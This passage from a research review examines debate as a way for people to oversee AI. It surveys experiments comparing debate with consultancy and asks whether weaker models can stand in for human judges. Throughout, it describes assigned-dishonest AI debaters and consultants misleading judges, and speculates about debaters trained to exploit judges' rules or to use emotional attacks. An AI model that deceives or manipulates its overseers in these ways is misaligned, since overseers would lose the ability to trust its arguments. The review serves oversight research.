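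In their own main experiment, Recchia and colleagues asked 106 freelancers 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The participants saw GPT-4's answer and knew that it was usually but not always right. They then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions for what to investigate.

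Participants' final accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so participants would have done about as well by accepting all its answers. Researching a question made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it.

Finding no contrary evidence is a good reason for confidence only if a mistake would have been easy to find. GPT-4's mistakes were not easy to find. For the questions it got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A better model could make better suggestions, so this failure may not last. People's tendency to treat an unsuccessful search as confirmation seems more likely to persist. Debate could reduce the harm from this tendency, because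 an opponent has a reason to find the evidence that the judge would miss.

### Training and choosing judges

Irving and Askell hoped that researchers could find or train "superjudges". They were thinking of superforecasters, the amateurs in Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project who predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals. Superforecasters stayed accurate for years, partly because they used methods that improved with practice. Even brief training in probability made ordinary forecasters more accurate, with a benefit still measurable one to two years later.

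This is good evidence that people can learn to judge better and keep the skill. But forecasters find out whether they were right, and world events don't adapt to their weaknesses the way a debater in training adapts to a judge's. A trained judge might have neither advantage on questions that nobody can check.

Some people seem to be better judges than others. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the two best judges judged 36 human debates between them and were right in all of them. A judge who is right 84% of the time has only about a 4% chance of judging 18 debates without a mistake, so these two were probably better than average. But selecting judges by their results exaggerates the difference, because the judges with the best results also tend to have been lucky. All the judges received feedback, so we can't tell from this experiment how much feedback improved their judgement.

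The experiment by Michael and colleagues shows that judges learn rules suited to the debaters they meet. Judges were not told to punish lying severely, but they usually ruled against a debater who had told an obvious lie. This is sensible if honest debaters seldom say anything false. But in 8% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had made a false statement and the opponent had exposed it. At least one honest debater lied on purpose, thinking it would help. A trained dishonest debater could learn to provoke false statements from an honest opponent, and the judges' rule would then favour the wrong answer.

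Irving and Askell also asked whether judging skill transfers from one subject to another. If it doesn't, there is little reason to think it will transfer to judging the arguments of advanced AI. They distinguished this skill from knowledge. Experts often lose their advantage outside their own field, but the ability to evaluate an argument might be more general.

The main human-only debate experiments can't settle this because each used one kind of question. Recchia and colleagues' experiment gives a hint, because the same people answered questions in four fields. In its statistical model, people differed much less than questions did. If an average participant gave the true answer a 50% probability, a participant one standard deviation better would have given it about 57%, while the average participant would have given it about 70% on a question one standard deviation easier.

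This suggests that choosing questions people can judge may matter more than choosing the best people. But the participants weren't judging debates, and most of the questions were too hard for all of them. A person's skill at evaluating arguments may make more of a difference when two debaters have laid out the evidence.

### Whether judges stay the same

Judges also have opinions about AI, which may change faster than their other biases. Recchia and colleagues worry that people who think a model is highly competent will favour its answer before the debate begins. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) found a sign of the opposite tendency in *A moral Turing test*.

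Researchers collected answers to 60 dilemmas from people and from two GPT-3.5 models. The dilemmas ranged from trivial ones, such as when to buy a new computer, to serious ones, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save five people. Another 230 people read the answers without labels, guessed whether a person or an AI had written each one, and said whether they agreed with the decision and the reasons for it. They guessed correctly 64% of the time when the set included the older model's answers, and 71% when it included the newer model's.

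People agreed less with answers they believed came from AI, regardless of who wrote them. But in dilemmas that involved harming someone directly, they agreed more with the newer model's answers than with human ones. They seemed to like the AI's answers as long as they thought a person had written them.

But the researchers didn't control what people believed about the source, so some participants may have disagreed with an answer first and then concluded that a machine had written it. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* avoids this problem by asking people to evaluate moral passages before telling them that a computer wrote some of them. Garcia and colleagues cite earlier research on persuasive writing, in which revealing the source reduced AI's advantage without lowering ratings of the AI-written work. This suggests that people favour human writers more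 than they dislike AI.

Garcia and colleagues expect the effect of believed authorship to last longer than their other findings, because they attribute it to loyalty towards one's own group rather than to anything about GPT-3.5. They say this needs testing with newer models. They ran their study in early 2024, and people who use AI more may come to trust it more or learn to recognise its habits. For example, Claude's persuasive advantage in Liu and colleagues' quiz shrank as people answered more questions.

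Distrust of AI would affect debate and consultancy differently. In a debate between two AIs with a human judge, the judge may distrust both debaters equally, so the same side could still win. In consultancy, the judge would reject more of the adviser's false answers but also more of its true ones. Replacing human debaters with AI could therefore change how the two protocols compare, even if every word of the arguments stayed the same.

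## Did the findings hold once language models did the debating?

Debate kept its advantage over consultancy in most experiments where language models replaced the human debaters and people still judged. Judges were about ten percentage points more accurate with debate in an experiment with GPT-4-Turbo in 2024 and in another with GPT-4o in 2025. Michael and colleagues had found the same lead with human debaters, but it disappeared when they used GPT-4 instead. Some other findings did not carry over. For example, judges no longer benefited from being able to ask questions. None of these experiments repeated the physics debates, where human debaters had exposed debate's most serious weakness.

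### The hidden stories again

Khan and colleagues took their questions from the same collection of science fiction stories as Michael and colleagues, and again hid the stories from the judges. Each question came with the true answer and the most tempting false one. In each of a debate's three rounds, each debater wrote up to 150 words without seeing what the other was writing. A consultant could write up to 300 words per round. Software compared every quotation with the story and marked the genuine ones, and the researchers told judges to trust only those.

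The debaters in the main test were two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model of late 2023. For each argument, the debater wrote 16 drafts, and GPT-4-Turbo, without access to the story, picked the one it rated most likely to persuade a judge. This selection requires no answer key, so a developer could also use it on questions whose answers nobody can check.

The researchers hired 30 judges and kept 21, based on how often they agreed with each other and how well they explained their decisions. They avoided choosing judges by accuracy because that would have required the correct answers. For a similar reason, they gave the judges no feedback after initial training, whereas Michael and colleagues had told theirs the answer after every debate. The judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions.

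Judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, both four points higher than Michael and colleagues' 84% and 74%. In a separate test on 24 questions, people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Samuel Bowman, who worked on both experiments, had suggested in his slides *Alignment Workshop 2023* (2023) that there might be few easy ways left to raise accuracy on these questions, because the debates between people had already taken many months of work with experienced debaters.

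Khan and colleagues also tested whether judges should take part in the debate. In one version, judges read a finished debate, and in the other they could comment or ask questions after each round. They were equally accurate in both, which surprised the researchers. In Irving and Askell's informal debates, by contrast, a judge who could ask questions seemed to do better. The subject may explain the difference. The layperson in the computer science debate had misunderstood the question, whereas a question about a story is usually clear and the judge mostly needs to see the right passage.

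The most common problems behind the judges' mistakes, however, were the same as in the experiment with people. Khan and colleagues read all 161 sessions that ended in a wrong verdict. In 67% of the debates among them, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, compared with 46% when people debated. In 26%, it had not responded properly to its opponent. In 74% of the consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, compared with 52% when the consultants were people. Neither analysis can show how often a dishonest debater missed a chance to win, because both covered only wrong verdicts.

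Overconfidence, one of the more stable findings about human judges, did not recur. Michael and colleagues' judges were overconfident when they felt almost certain, but Khan and colleagues' judges were underconfident after debates. Judges who had read a finished debate were at least 75% confident on 65% of questions, and they got 94% of those right. Their overall accuracy was 88%, so they must have been right on about 77% of the remaining questions, where their confidence was below 75%. The answer form may have contributed to the underconfidence, because it did not accept any confidence above 95%.

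Combining the verdicts of several judges also helped. With up to six judges per question, and more weight for the more confident ones, accuracy in debate rose to between 95% and 98%. A simple majority of five judges who are each right 88% of the time would be right almost 99% of the time if their mistakes were independent, so these judges seem to have shared only a few of their errors. Khan and colleagues could not tell whether combining verdicts cancelled out mistakes by the judges or by the honest debaters. Debaters trained against those judges might also find the errors the judges share.

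### More persuasive debaters

If debate is to work with advanced AI, judges should not become less accurate as debaters become more persuasive. Khan and colleagues tested this by having models judge a tournament between 20 debaters. They created the debaters from four models by varying the number of drafts and letting some revise their arguments after criticism. Each debater received two chess-style ratings, one for defending true answers and one for defending false ones. When a debater faces a copy of itself, the honest copy's chance of winning depends only on the gap between these ratings. If both ratings rise by 100 points, the debater is more persuasive but the judge's accuracy stays the same.

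In the tournament, the more persuasive a debater was overall, the larger its advantage when it had the true answer, and the more accurate the judge was when two copies of it debated. With the best-of-16 version of GPT-4-Turbo, the judge was about 76% accurate, which corresponds to an advantage of roughly 200 points for the debater with the true answer. Khan and colleagues saw the same trend with three model judges and described it as weak evidence that optimal play leads to the truth.

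Consultants showed the opposite trend. As the researchers selected more persuasive drafts, consultants improved most at defending false answers, and the judge became less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that developers had already trained the models to argue well for true answers, so selection had more room to improve arguments for false ones. If so, opponents in debate must have been able to answer many of the better false arguments, because the honest side gained more from selection there than the dishonest side did.

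Better evidence may have raised the judge's accuracy as much as better rhetoric did. The stronger debaters correctly quoted longer passages, while weaker ones more often invented quotations or repeated themselves. A judge who sees better evidence should be more accurate, but this is little evidence of what happens when debaters become more persuasive in other ways, such as by sounding more confident. The trend was also weaker when a model other than the judge picked the drafts.

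Khan and colleagues made one such comparison with human judges, who were less accurate when they read debates between weaker debaters, based on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, than when the debaters were based on GPT-4-Turbo. This result agrees with the tournament, but the judges saw different questions, and two levels of skill can't show whether accuracy would keep rising with debaters stronger than GPT-4-Turbo.

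An earlier experiment at Anthropic had not found the trend. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023), Radhakrishnan used reinforcement learning to train Claude 2 to argue about hidden stories. Each debater made a single argument without access to its opponent's. A model judge trained alongside the debaters and learned from the correct answers. Its accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge given no arguments stayed at about 67%.

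That improvement came from a better judge. Stronger debaters did not make any given judge much more accurate, and accuracy fell sharply when one debater was much stronger than the other. Radhakrishnan thought the limits of the models of the time probably explained why stronger debaters helped so little. Another reason could be that the debaters couldn't answer each other, although Arnesen and colleagues later found that training debaters made a model judge somewhat more accurate even when each debater spoke only once. Radhakrishnan's experiment had no human judges, and adding them was one of his proposed next steps.

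### Judges with opinions

Rahman and colleagues chose claims about COVID-19 rather than a story the judges had never read, on which most people would have no opinion. This let them compare judges with mainstream and sceptical views of the pandemic. GPT-4o screened a set of fact-checked claims against criteria partly drawn from Irving and Askell, such as whether a false version would be plausible. The researchers then reviewed the remaining claims by hand and kept 121. In each three-round session, the GPT-4o debaters and consultants had reference sources to cite.

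| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate finished ten points ahead of consultancy, but it already led by almost two points before the judges had read any arguments. The final lead was 15 points among judges with mainstream views and less than five among sceptical judges, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.2).

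The two groups did about equally well with debate, so the difference between them comes from consultancy. When a consultant argued against a correct first answer, 60% of the judges with mainstream views gave it up, compared with 39% of the sceptics. Rahman and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups in debate's lead over consultancy (p = 0.13), so the difference they observed may be due to chance. If it is real, perhaps people who are sceptical about official advice on COVID-19 are also more sceptical about what an AI system tells them.

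The experiment is also a weaker test of prior beliefs than it seems, because sceptical judges were almost as accurate as the others before they heard any arguments. Their general views about vaccines or the origin of the virus apparently had little effect on how they judged specific claims, such as how well a cloth mask filters aerosols. Debate might be less effective for a claim that one group rejects because of those views.

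Averaged over judges who started out right and wrong, honest consultants raised accuracy from 62% to 84%, and dishonest ones lowered it from 61% to 37%. At those rates, a consultant that argued for the true answer more than about 70% of the time would have made judges more accurate than debate did. An AI adviser that gave its best answer might well have been right that often, but the researchers didn't test one.

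The final version of the paper adds human judges for claims about climate change. Rahman and colleagues report that debate's lead ranged from 4% to 10% across COVID-19 and climate claims. The lead was ten points for COVID-19, so it was probably smaller for climate.

Rahman and colleagues also replaced the human judges with models. Some of these were instances of GPT-4o with a persona, which gave them the age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of one of the human judges:

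| Judge | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, without a persona | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o with a persona hidden from the debaters | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o with a persona known to the debaters | 78.5% |

Rahman and colleagues took this as a sign that models with personas could help supervise AI. However, the personas did not make GPT-4o judge debates much like the people they described. A judge with a persona reached the same verdict as its human counterpart in 66% of debates. Two judges who are right 78% and 70% of the time would agree in about 61% of debates even if their mistakes were unrelated. GPT-4o without a persona agreed with people slightly more often, in 68% of debates, even though it was less accurate. The personas raised accuracy, but the verdicts GPT-4o gave with them are not evidence of how people with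 those beliefs would judge.

### Comparing human and AI debaters

The table lists the experiments in which people judged. A dash means that the researchers did not test that condition.

| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | Questions | Evidence hidden from judges | Debate | Consultancy | Unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | Freelance writers | 194 crowd workers | Stories | No | 67.7–71.7% | – | 62.5–70.2% |
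| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | Freelance writers | 16 selected freelancers | Stories | No | 72.2% | – | – |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Mostly competitive debaters | The same group of 19 people | Stories | Yes | 84% | 74% | About 50% |
| Michael and colleagues, AI debaters | GPT-4 | From the same group | Stories | Yes | 78% | 80% | About 50% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 drafts | 21 selected annotators | Stories | Yes | 88% | 78% | 60% |
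| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 68 people with known views | COVID-19 claims | Debaters had sources to cite | 70.1% | 60.0% | 61–63% |

The unaided judges in Parrish and colleagues' experiment could read the story. The 50% for Michael and colleagues is an estimate based on judges' confidence before the debate.

The accuracy figures are hard to compare across rows. GPT-4o's debates led to much less accurate verdicts than GPT-4-Turbo's, but GPT-4o debated claims about COVID-19, a different task with no story to settle the answer. Even the two experiments with hidden stories differed in more than their debaters. Michael and colleagues left out questions that one or two sentences of the story could settle, which may have made their questions harder. Their judges also sometimes stopped debates too early, which Khan and colleagues prevented by fixing the number of rounds. We therefore can't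 conclude that GPT-4-Turbo debated better than the students just because judges were right 88% of the time with GPT-4-Turbo and 84% with the students.

Comparisons within an experiment are more reliable, because the task and the judges stay the same. Debate's ten-point lead over consultancy has appeared with competitive debaters, with GPT-4-Turbo and with GPT-4o, across two subjects and three groups of judges. This supports Irving and Askell's hope that rankings of protocols would transfer better than absolute accuracy.

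The exception is GPT-4 in Michael and colleagues' experiment. This is also the closest to a direct test of transfer, because they changed the debaters but drew judges from the same pool. However, they did not add GPT-4 until five months after they began collecting debates. Debate was ten points ahead of consultancy with human debaters and two points behind with GPT-4. If we treat the sessions as independent, the 95% confidence interval for this twelve-point change is about −4 to 28, so replacing people with GPT-4 may have had no effect on debate's lead.

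Michael and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing and deceiving, or that their instructions were not good enough. A trial that Khan and colleagues ran before their main test makes the second explanation more plausible. It used what seems to be the same version of GPT-4, without choosing among drafts, and debate still beat consultancy. Judges who read finished debates were right at least 86% of the time in that trial, as in all the others. GPT-4 could evidently debate well enough in a suitable format, though the questions may also have been easier.

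AI systems became better at lying. Dishonest GPT-4 consultants had seldom fooled Michael and colleagues' judges, but when GPT-4o was the dishonest consultant, people were right about COVID-19 only 37% of the time. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but a result that depends on models being bad at lying should not be extended to later models.

Parrish and colleagues' finding that arguments added nothing to quotations recurred only when a model was the judge. Khan and colleagues removed the arguments and the quotations in turn, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. It was most accurate with only the quotations, less accurate with both, and least accurate with only the arguments. The arguments gave the dishonest side more room to mislead. In debates about stories, the opponent may therefore help mainly by showing the judge relevant passages. If so, debate would be a weaker basis for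 supervising AI on questions where the judge has to follow a chain of reasoning.

Evidence about overconfidence is now mixed. Judges were overconfident in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, as they were in Michael and colleagues', but underconfident in Khan and colleagues'. Khan and colleagues' selected judges may have been more careful, or the stories may have given them firmer evidence than the claims about COVID-19 did.

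### What these experiments leave out

None of the AI debaters in the table had been trained to win debates. Michael and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues gave ordinary models instructions. Khan and colleagues chose the best of 16 drafts, which is a very short search compared with training. They used a model to predict which drafts would persuade, so the debaters never learned from the human judges' own mistakes. In the experiments that did train debaters, including Kenton and colleagues' recent one, the judges were models.

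Khan and colleagues also found that models arguing for a false answer would often concede. They reduced this by adjusting the instructions and using the most plausible false answer for each question, but they still doubted whether their results would apply to deceptive models. A concession makes it easy for the judge to choose the correct answer, and a debater trained to win would stop conceding.

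The results also depended on verified quotations. Without them, a dishonest debater could make up a version of the story in which its answer was correct, and the judge would have no way to tell. Khan and colleagues expect useful forms of debate to rely on evidence the judge can trust, such as published data or the output of a simulator. However, some of a model's knowledge has no source to quote.

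All of these debates were free-form, meaning that debaters could raise any point and the judge weighed the whole transcript. In the original proposal and the later OpenAI physics debates, the exchange instead narrows to a single claim that the judge can check. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines the limits of the free-form format. The difference in format matters for obfuscated arguments, in which a flaw is buried in a long chain of reasoning. AI debaters arguing about a story have little reason to build such chains, so their good results are not evidence that the problem has gone away.

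The models are also old. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Carro and colleagues used the much newer Claude Opus 4.5, and people still corrected their judgements through debate. Like the older models, though, Opus 4.5 argued for assigned statements and had not been trained against its judges.

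## Can a weaker AI model stand in for the human judge?

A weaker model can help researchers find faults in a debate protocol, but its accuracy is a poor predictor of human accuracy. The best evidence comes from experiments published in 2026, in which people and models judged debates from the same set. People became more accurate after reading a debate, while most models did not improve or got worse. The models already knew most of the answers, and some judged badly for reasons that may not apply to people.

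### Why researchers use model judges

Researchers can collect decisions more easily from model judges than from people. In the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, 507 people made one final decision each, while the model judges made more than 75,000.

Researchers can also choose how capable a model judge is. They can pair a strong model with a much weaker judge to represent the gap between a superhuman system and a person.

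This adds a second transfer to the one from human debaters to AI debaters. In the notation used earlier, the shift in judges is

$$A(J_{\text{model}}, D_{\text{AI}}, Q_{\text{known}}, P)-A(J_{\text{lab}}, D_{\text{AI}}, Q_{\text{known}}, P).$$

Researchers can measure this shift for today's debaters by showing the same debates to people and to models.

The gain from debate also depends on how much the judge already knew, because it is the judge's accuracy after reading a debate minus their accuracy without one. Suppose two judges rely entirely on the debate and each get 80% of the questions right. If one would otherwise have guessed between two answers, that judge gains 30 points, while one who would have got 90% right alone loses 10. Two judges can therefore be equally good at assessing arguments and still get opposite results from debate.

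### Early results with weak judges

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran the first broad test of this kind at Google DeepMind. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a leading large language model (LLM) at the time, argued about two-option questions from nine datasets. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and three weaker models.

In three of the datasets, the debaters could quote from an article that the judge couldn't see. On these datasets, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, was more accurate with debate than when answering alone. But all the judges did better still when they could read the article themselves.

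In the other six datasets the judge could see everything the debaters saw, so the debaters' only advantage was their ability. On the five of these that used only text, covering subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the results depended on the judge:

| Judge | Accuracy with debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
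| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Lower |

Kenton and colleagues thought Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro had no stronger model to learn from. They considered the two judges in between the most informative about supervising stronger AI, and those two gained little or nothing from debate.

Debate beat consultancy on every dataset, though consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time. When the consultant instead defended the answer it would have chosen, judges found it about as convincing when that answer was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued against the model's chosen answer, judges were much better at noticing when it was wrong, but somewhat worse at accepting it when it was right.

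The researchers warned that judging debates may be unfamiliar to language models, because developers mostly train and test them on answering questions directly. People have more practice at hearing two sides of an argument. If this difference explains the weak results, human judges might gain more from the same debates than the models did.

### The same debates, judged by people and models

Carro and colleagues tested this with 100 questions, ten on each of ten scientific and technological developments that many people don't know about. Every question offered a true statement and a false one that fitted a broader misconception. In one question, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the government had paid for exploratory research and then decided supersonic flight wasn't viable.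 People who think nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will tend to choose the false statement.

Participants chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debate had three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. Other participants questioned a single Opus 4.5 consultant instead. The researchers balanced the groups so that roughly half the participants started with the misconception.

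| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 92 | 80 |
| Right beforehand | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right afterwards | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Started wrong and switched to the true statement | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Started right and switched to the false statement | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Average confidence before and after (0 to 100) | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

The rise in accuracy with debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028). The two protocols corrected similar shares of the people who started out wrong. But of the people who started out right, 18 of 41 switched to the wrong answer after consultancy, compared with only 4 of 38 after debate. The opponent seems to have helped mainly by keeping people who were already right from being misled. Consultancy also raised confidence the most, although it didn't make people more accurate.

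The gain of 16 points probably overstates the benefit of debate. The debate group started below the 50% that guessing would give, so its accuracy would have risen if people had guessed again. If the 23 people who changed their answers had been guessing, we would expect about 14 to switch to the true statement and 9 to the false one. The actual numbers were 19 and 4, so guessing is unlikely to explain the whole gain. But the group's final accuracy of 57.6% is still low, and with only 92 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 68%.

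Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same development. 58.4% of them answered it correctly, compared with 50.6% on their first question. The debate may have corrected the broader misconception, but the difference could be due to chance.

The researchers then gave the debates to eight models, without telling them what to believe:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
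|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |

Among the models, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are statistically significant. Before the debate, all eight models knew far more than the people did, probably because they had seen the facts in training. They were weaker than Opus 4.5 on general benchmarks, but their knowledge of these subjects made them poor stand-ins for a person who lacks it.

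Another problem with the three small models at the top of the list was that they favoured whichever argument came first. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Most of the three models' errors came from debates in which the true side came second, so we can learn little from them about how well a person could follow the arguments.

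To make the models start out wrong more often, Carro and colleagues instructed them to hold either the true general belief or the misconception. This worked, but the models responded to debate in very different ways:

| Judge | Accuracy when starting from the true belief | Accuracy when starting from the misconception |
|---|---|---|
| People | 61.7% → 70.2% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
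| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

Debate pushed GPT-5.2 further towards whichever belief it had been assigned, and Claude seemed to move the same way, but debate corrected some of the errors of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It's unclear what these differences mean, because the instructions told a judge to answer from the assigned point of view but to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept the false belief may have been unconvinced by the debate, or it may have been answering in its assigned role.

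The results for people have limits too. The questions were simple in structure and required facts rather than a long chain of reasoning. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, experts did not check them, and the debaters assigned to argue them had not trained against the judges. However, people gained without the hidden text and quotation-checking software that earlier experiments had relied on, and they were told not to look anything up.

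### Juries of people and juries of models

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one, which Voudouris, Witte and Akata had proposed as a defence against judge hacking. For human judges, they sorted existing verdicts into 72 groups of three, with each group judging the same debate. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy was 45.8% before and 65.3% after.

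Most of that rise came from debate rather than from voting. In the experiments that supplied the votes, individuals were right about 59% of the time after a debate. If three such people make independent mistakes, their majority is right

$$3(0.59)^2(0.41)+(0.59)^3\approx 63\%$$

of the time, almost exactly what the researchers found. Small juries of people who mostly err independently gain only a few points when each member is right so seldom.

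Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. After reading a debate, small groups of people talked for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another version, each person discussed the debate with two models that argued for opposite statements. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance.

For the models, the effect of discussion depended on the panel's makeup. Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% during discussion on panels of seven judges with varied personas, drawn from five different models. It fell from 50.9% to 48.1% on panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and requiring three copies to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority tended to switch to the majority's view, whether or not it was right. The varied panels differed in both models and personas, so it is unclear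 which of the two helped.

Increasing the panel from three judges to seven made no reliable difference, but the experiment's design made a large gain from voting unlikely. The researchers gave the misconception to a majority of judges on half the panels, and most judges kept the belief they were given, so a vote on those panels would usually be wrong regardless of the number of judges. The results support the worry that voting preserves shared errors, but they don't measure how often members of a real jury, who aren't assigned beliefs, would share an error.

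### When the critic knows better than the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) looks for conditions that predict whether a model judge will benefit from debate. A strong model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a second copy of it, the critic, said whether it agreed. A weaker model from the same family then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the strong model defended its solution without a critic.

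The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, which penalises a judge for approving everything. For each class of solution, correct and incorrect, the F1 score combines precision $p$ (how often the judge is right when it assigns that label) and recall $r$ (how many solutions in that class it finds):

$$F_1=\frac{2pr}{p+r}.$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves all of them has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of 0.378, because its F1 score for incorrect solutions is zero.

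Adding the critic raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and had no effect on the other two. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. Neither was true of the other two pairs. For example, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

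Because there were only five pairs, and the two conditions always held or failed together, the experiment can't show whether each one is necessary. In a follow-up, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added mathematics problems, and debate helped in five of eight combinations of models and subjects. There is also reason to doubt how much the successful judges were checking. For one of them, Qwen3.5-35B, recall fell from 0.88 when the critic was right to 0.47 when the critic was wrong.

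Critics' mistakes on harder problems explain some of that fall, but Elasky and colleagues concluded that judges were probably often "rubber stamping" the critic's view. The high rates of checking in the successful pairs don't contradict this, because the researchers measured those rates only for verdicts that turned out to be right. In the original three successful pairs, the judges' scores were also within three points of the critic's, so a developer could have got similar results by using the critic alone.

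Copying the critic is harmless if the critic is honest, and these critics had no reason to lie, since they were free to agree with the solution. A commenter on the follow-up objected that the method was closer to an assisted grader than to adversarial debate, and that macro-F1 might favour it. The researchers replied that plain accuracy had also risen in the five successful cases, by 2.5 to 10.9 points. The first objection still stands, because a judge who copies the critic gives no protection against a critic trying to win with a false claim.

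### Is there a threshold?

These results allow a first test of Irving and Askell's idea, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, that debate amplifies the strengths of judges above some threshold of ability and the weaknesses of judges below it. Irving and Askell also wrote that the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall below it on many of them.

The weakest model judges do tend to get the least from debate. Gemma 7B gained nothing in the 2024 experiment, even with hidden articles, and the smallest judge that Elasky and colleagues tested gained nothing from critics in either programming or mathematics. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, add evidence from 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models had given different answers, one of them correct. The judges were two small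 models that were right only about 20% of the time on their own:

| What the judge had to go on | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both models | 57.0% |
| A discussion in which the models tried to resolve their disagreement | 62.1% |

Debate helped a great deal compared with no assistance, but the judges still did no better than chance at choosing between the two answers. Always siding with the stronger model would have given 64.6% accuracy, more than any of the protocols. When Jiang and colleagues grouped judges by ability for one pair of models, the collaborative discussion beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges, but debate was ahead by about three points with the two stronger groups.

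But the collaborative protocol is not a safe replacement for weak judges. Jiang and colleagues assumed that both models would honestly try to find the truth, and the judge they checked accepted the models' agreed answer at least 99% of the time. If both models agreed on a false answer, the judge would almost certainly accept it.

Other results don't fit a single threshold. A judge can also be too similar to the debaters to gain anything, as Gemini 1.5 Pro was in 2024. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the gap in ability is moderate. This would explain why Claude Sonnet 4 and the small models both did worse after debate. But the human judges presumably had the largest gap, and they gained the most. The researchers call their explanation tentative because they didn't vary the gap directly.

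The contradiction is smaller if knowledge and judging skill are separate. People had the lowest unaided accuracy of the judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment, but they may have been among the best at changing their minds for good reasons. A threshold for debate would have to concern that skill. Benchmark scores mostly measure knowledge, so the lowest-scoring model is not necessarily the best stand-in for a person judging a superhuman system.

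### What model judges can tell us about people

Model judges are most useful for finding ways a protocol might fail. For instance, when Wells and colleagues trained a critic against a small model judge, it learned to save emotional attacks for the end, when nobody could reply. Researchers would have needed many human verdicts to discover this through training, but they need far fewer to test whether the trick works on people. Until they run that test, they won't know whether people share the weakness. Some of a model's mistakes may be specific to that model, as Llama's preference for the first argument suggests.

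Weaker models are also reasonable stand-ins for human judges when comparing protocols with hidden evidence. Neither a model nor a person can know the contents of a newly written story, so both start near chance and depend on the debaters. In Khan and colleagues' experiments with hidden stories, human and model judges both did better with debate than with consultancy, and neither benefited from asking the debaters questions. When the evidence isn't hidden, models are less reliable stand-ins, even for comparing debate with consultancy. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, that comparison favoured debate for people but showed no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 4.

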